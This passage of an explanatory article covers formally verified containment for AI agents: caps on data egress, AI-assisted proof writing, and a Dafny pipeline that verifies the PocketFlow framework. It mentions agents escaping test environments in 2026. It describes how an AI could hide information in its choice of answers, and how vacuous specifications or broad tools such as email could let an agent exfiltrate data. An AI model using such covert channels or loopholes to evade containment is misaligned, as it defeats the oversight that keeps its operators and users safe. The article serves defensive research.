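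The authors disclose commercial interests. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and one co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents. They say formal verification is among the recommendations that could expand Watertight AI's market. Independent reviewers at the research organisation RAND read the disclosure before assessing the paper. The experts consulted produced the ranking, but Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop.

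A limit on data leaving a network can work like the transfer cap, with bytes in place of dollars. Suppose an AI model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. If a gateway lets out at most 1 gigabyte a day, and nothing can leave by another route, a thief needs at least 1,000 days to copy all the weights. The designer must prove that the gateway's counter works correctly and secure every other connection. In 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments through boundaries that nobody had proved secure.

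The limit does little to protect small secrets such as passwords, which take only a few bytes. An AI can also hide information in answers that look harmless. If it can choose the order of ten payments, it has 3,628,800 options and can encode almost 22 bits. *In response to critiques* suggests making the verifier prove that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit.

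### Can AI make proofs cheaper?

All these plans need far more proofs than people can write by hand. The seL4 kernel alone took about 25 person-years.

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and that Meta reached 82.6% in 2022. On miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems for proof software, *In response to critiques* reports that the success rate rose from 26% to 63% within a year. Finding proofs is hard largely because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If an AI splits a proof of 20 yes-or-no choices into two halves of ten, it searches 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations instead of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

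But these tests supply the statement to prove, whereas a bank that wants verified software also has to write the specification. Dickson expects AI to help with proving but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling and specification. Proponents expect AI to help with those tasks too, by drafting parts of models and finding surprising cases for experts to judge.

### An AI-written proof for a containment layer

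In *Containment Verification* (May 2026), Moon and Varshney tried to automate both specification and proof for a small piece of agent software. Their pipeline uses two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, to write in Dafny. Dafny is a programming language whose tool checks code against its specification, sometimes with hints from the programmer.

They applied it to PocketFlow, a minimal framework that connects a language model to its tools. As with the transfer cap, the proof assumes nothing about the model, treating it as a procedure with no code inside that may return any of four kinds of action with any contents. Dafny has to show that, whatever the model returns, the agent reads files only in a permitted folder, calls only tools on a list, and takes only a limited number of steps.

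The pipeline writes a simple model of what the framework may do and a detailed model of how it works, then proves that the detailed model refines the simple one. Dafny translates the verified code into the Python that runs.

If an AI writes both the code and the specification, the specification might just describe what the code does. Suppose a programmer types a limit of $10,000 instead of $1,000. A model that reads the code might write the specification "transfers at most $10,000", and the proof would succeed despite the error. Moon and Varshney therefore hide the code from the model while it writes the safety property. They give it only the list of possible actions and a template for the property. Later steps can use the code but can't weaken the property.

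Three further tests precede the final proof:

- Dafny must be able to read the specification and find no type errors within 30 seconds.
- When the pipeline removes the essential content of the proof, Dafny must reject what is left. If the empty version passes, the specification demands too little.
- When an AI model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, Dafny must reject that too.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two agent programs, with and without hiding the code. Every part passed all three tests, and Dafny completed each final proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The runs took far less effort than seL4 did, but PocketFlow is far simpler, with only four kinds of action.

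The runs also exposed an empty specification that passed all three tests. One of the programs, which looks up documents to answer questions, took actions that the template had no field for. When the AI could see the code, it left the closest field blank. A rule about every entry in that field was then true because there were no entries. Similarly, if the bank's program never added any payment to s, s ≤ 1,000 would hold while the account emptied. When the AI couldn't see the code, it recorded the program's actions in the closest field, which gave the rule something to check. Moon and Varshney recommend also testing that each rule applies to at least one situation the program can reach.

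### What the containment proof covers

The method works for what Moon and Varshney call boundary-enforceable properties. A program can check such a property from the requested action, its arguments, the resulting event and the system's state, without interpreting what any text means. "Transfers at most $1,000 a day" qualifies if the state includes the running total. Being truthful and avoiding harm to the customer do not qualify.

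The guarantee also holds only if every outside effect passes through the four actions. The trusted computing base includes the rules, Dafny and its compiler, and the small piece of code that receives the model's choice of action. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, because the proof doesn't cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware.

A designer can also make the guarantee almost worthless by allowing too broad an action. If a permitted tool runs any command the agent types, the framework can prove that the agent used only that tool, but the command could still delete a database.

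Even a narrow tool can cause harm if the rules ignore what the agent sends to it. PocketFlow's policy checks whether a tool is on the list, but not the arguments the agent passes to it. If the list includes email, the agent can read a customer's file in the permitted folder and send it to a thief without breaking a rule. The designer could add a rule that limits the recipients, and Dafny could check that rule too.
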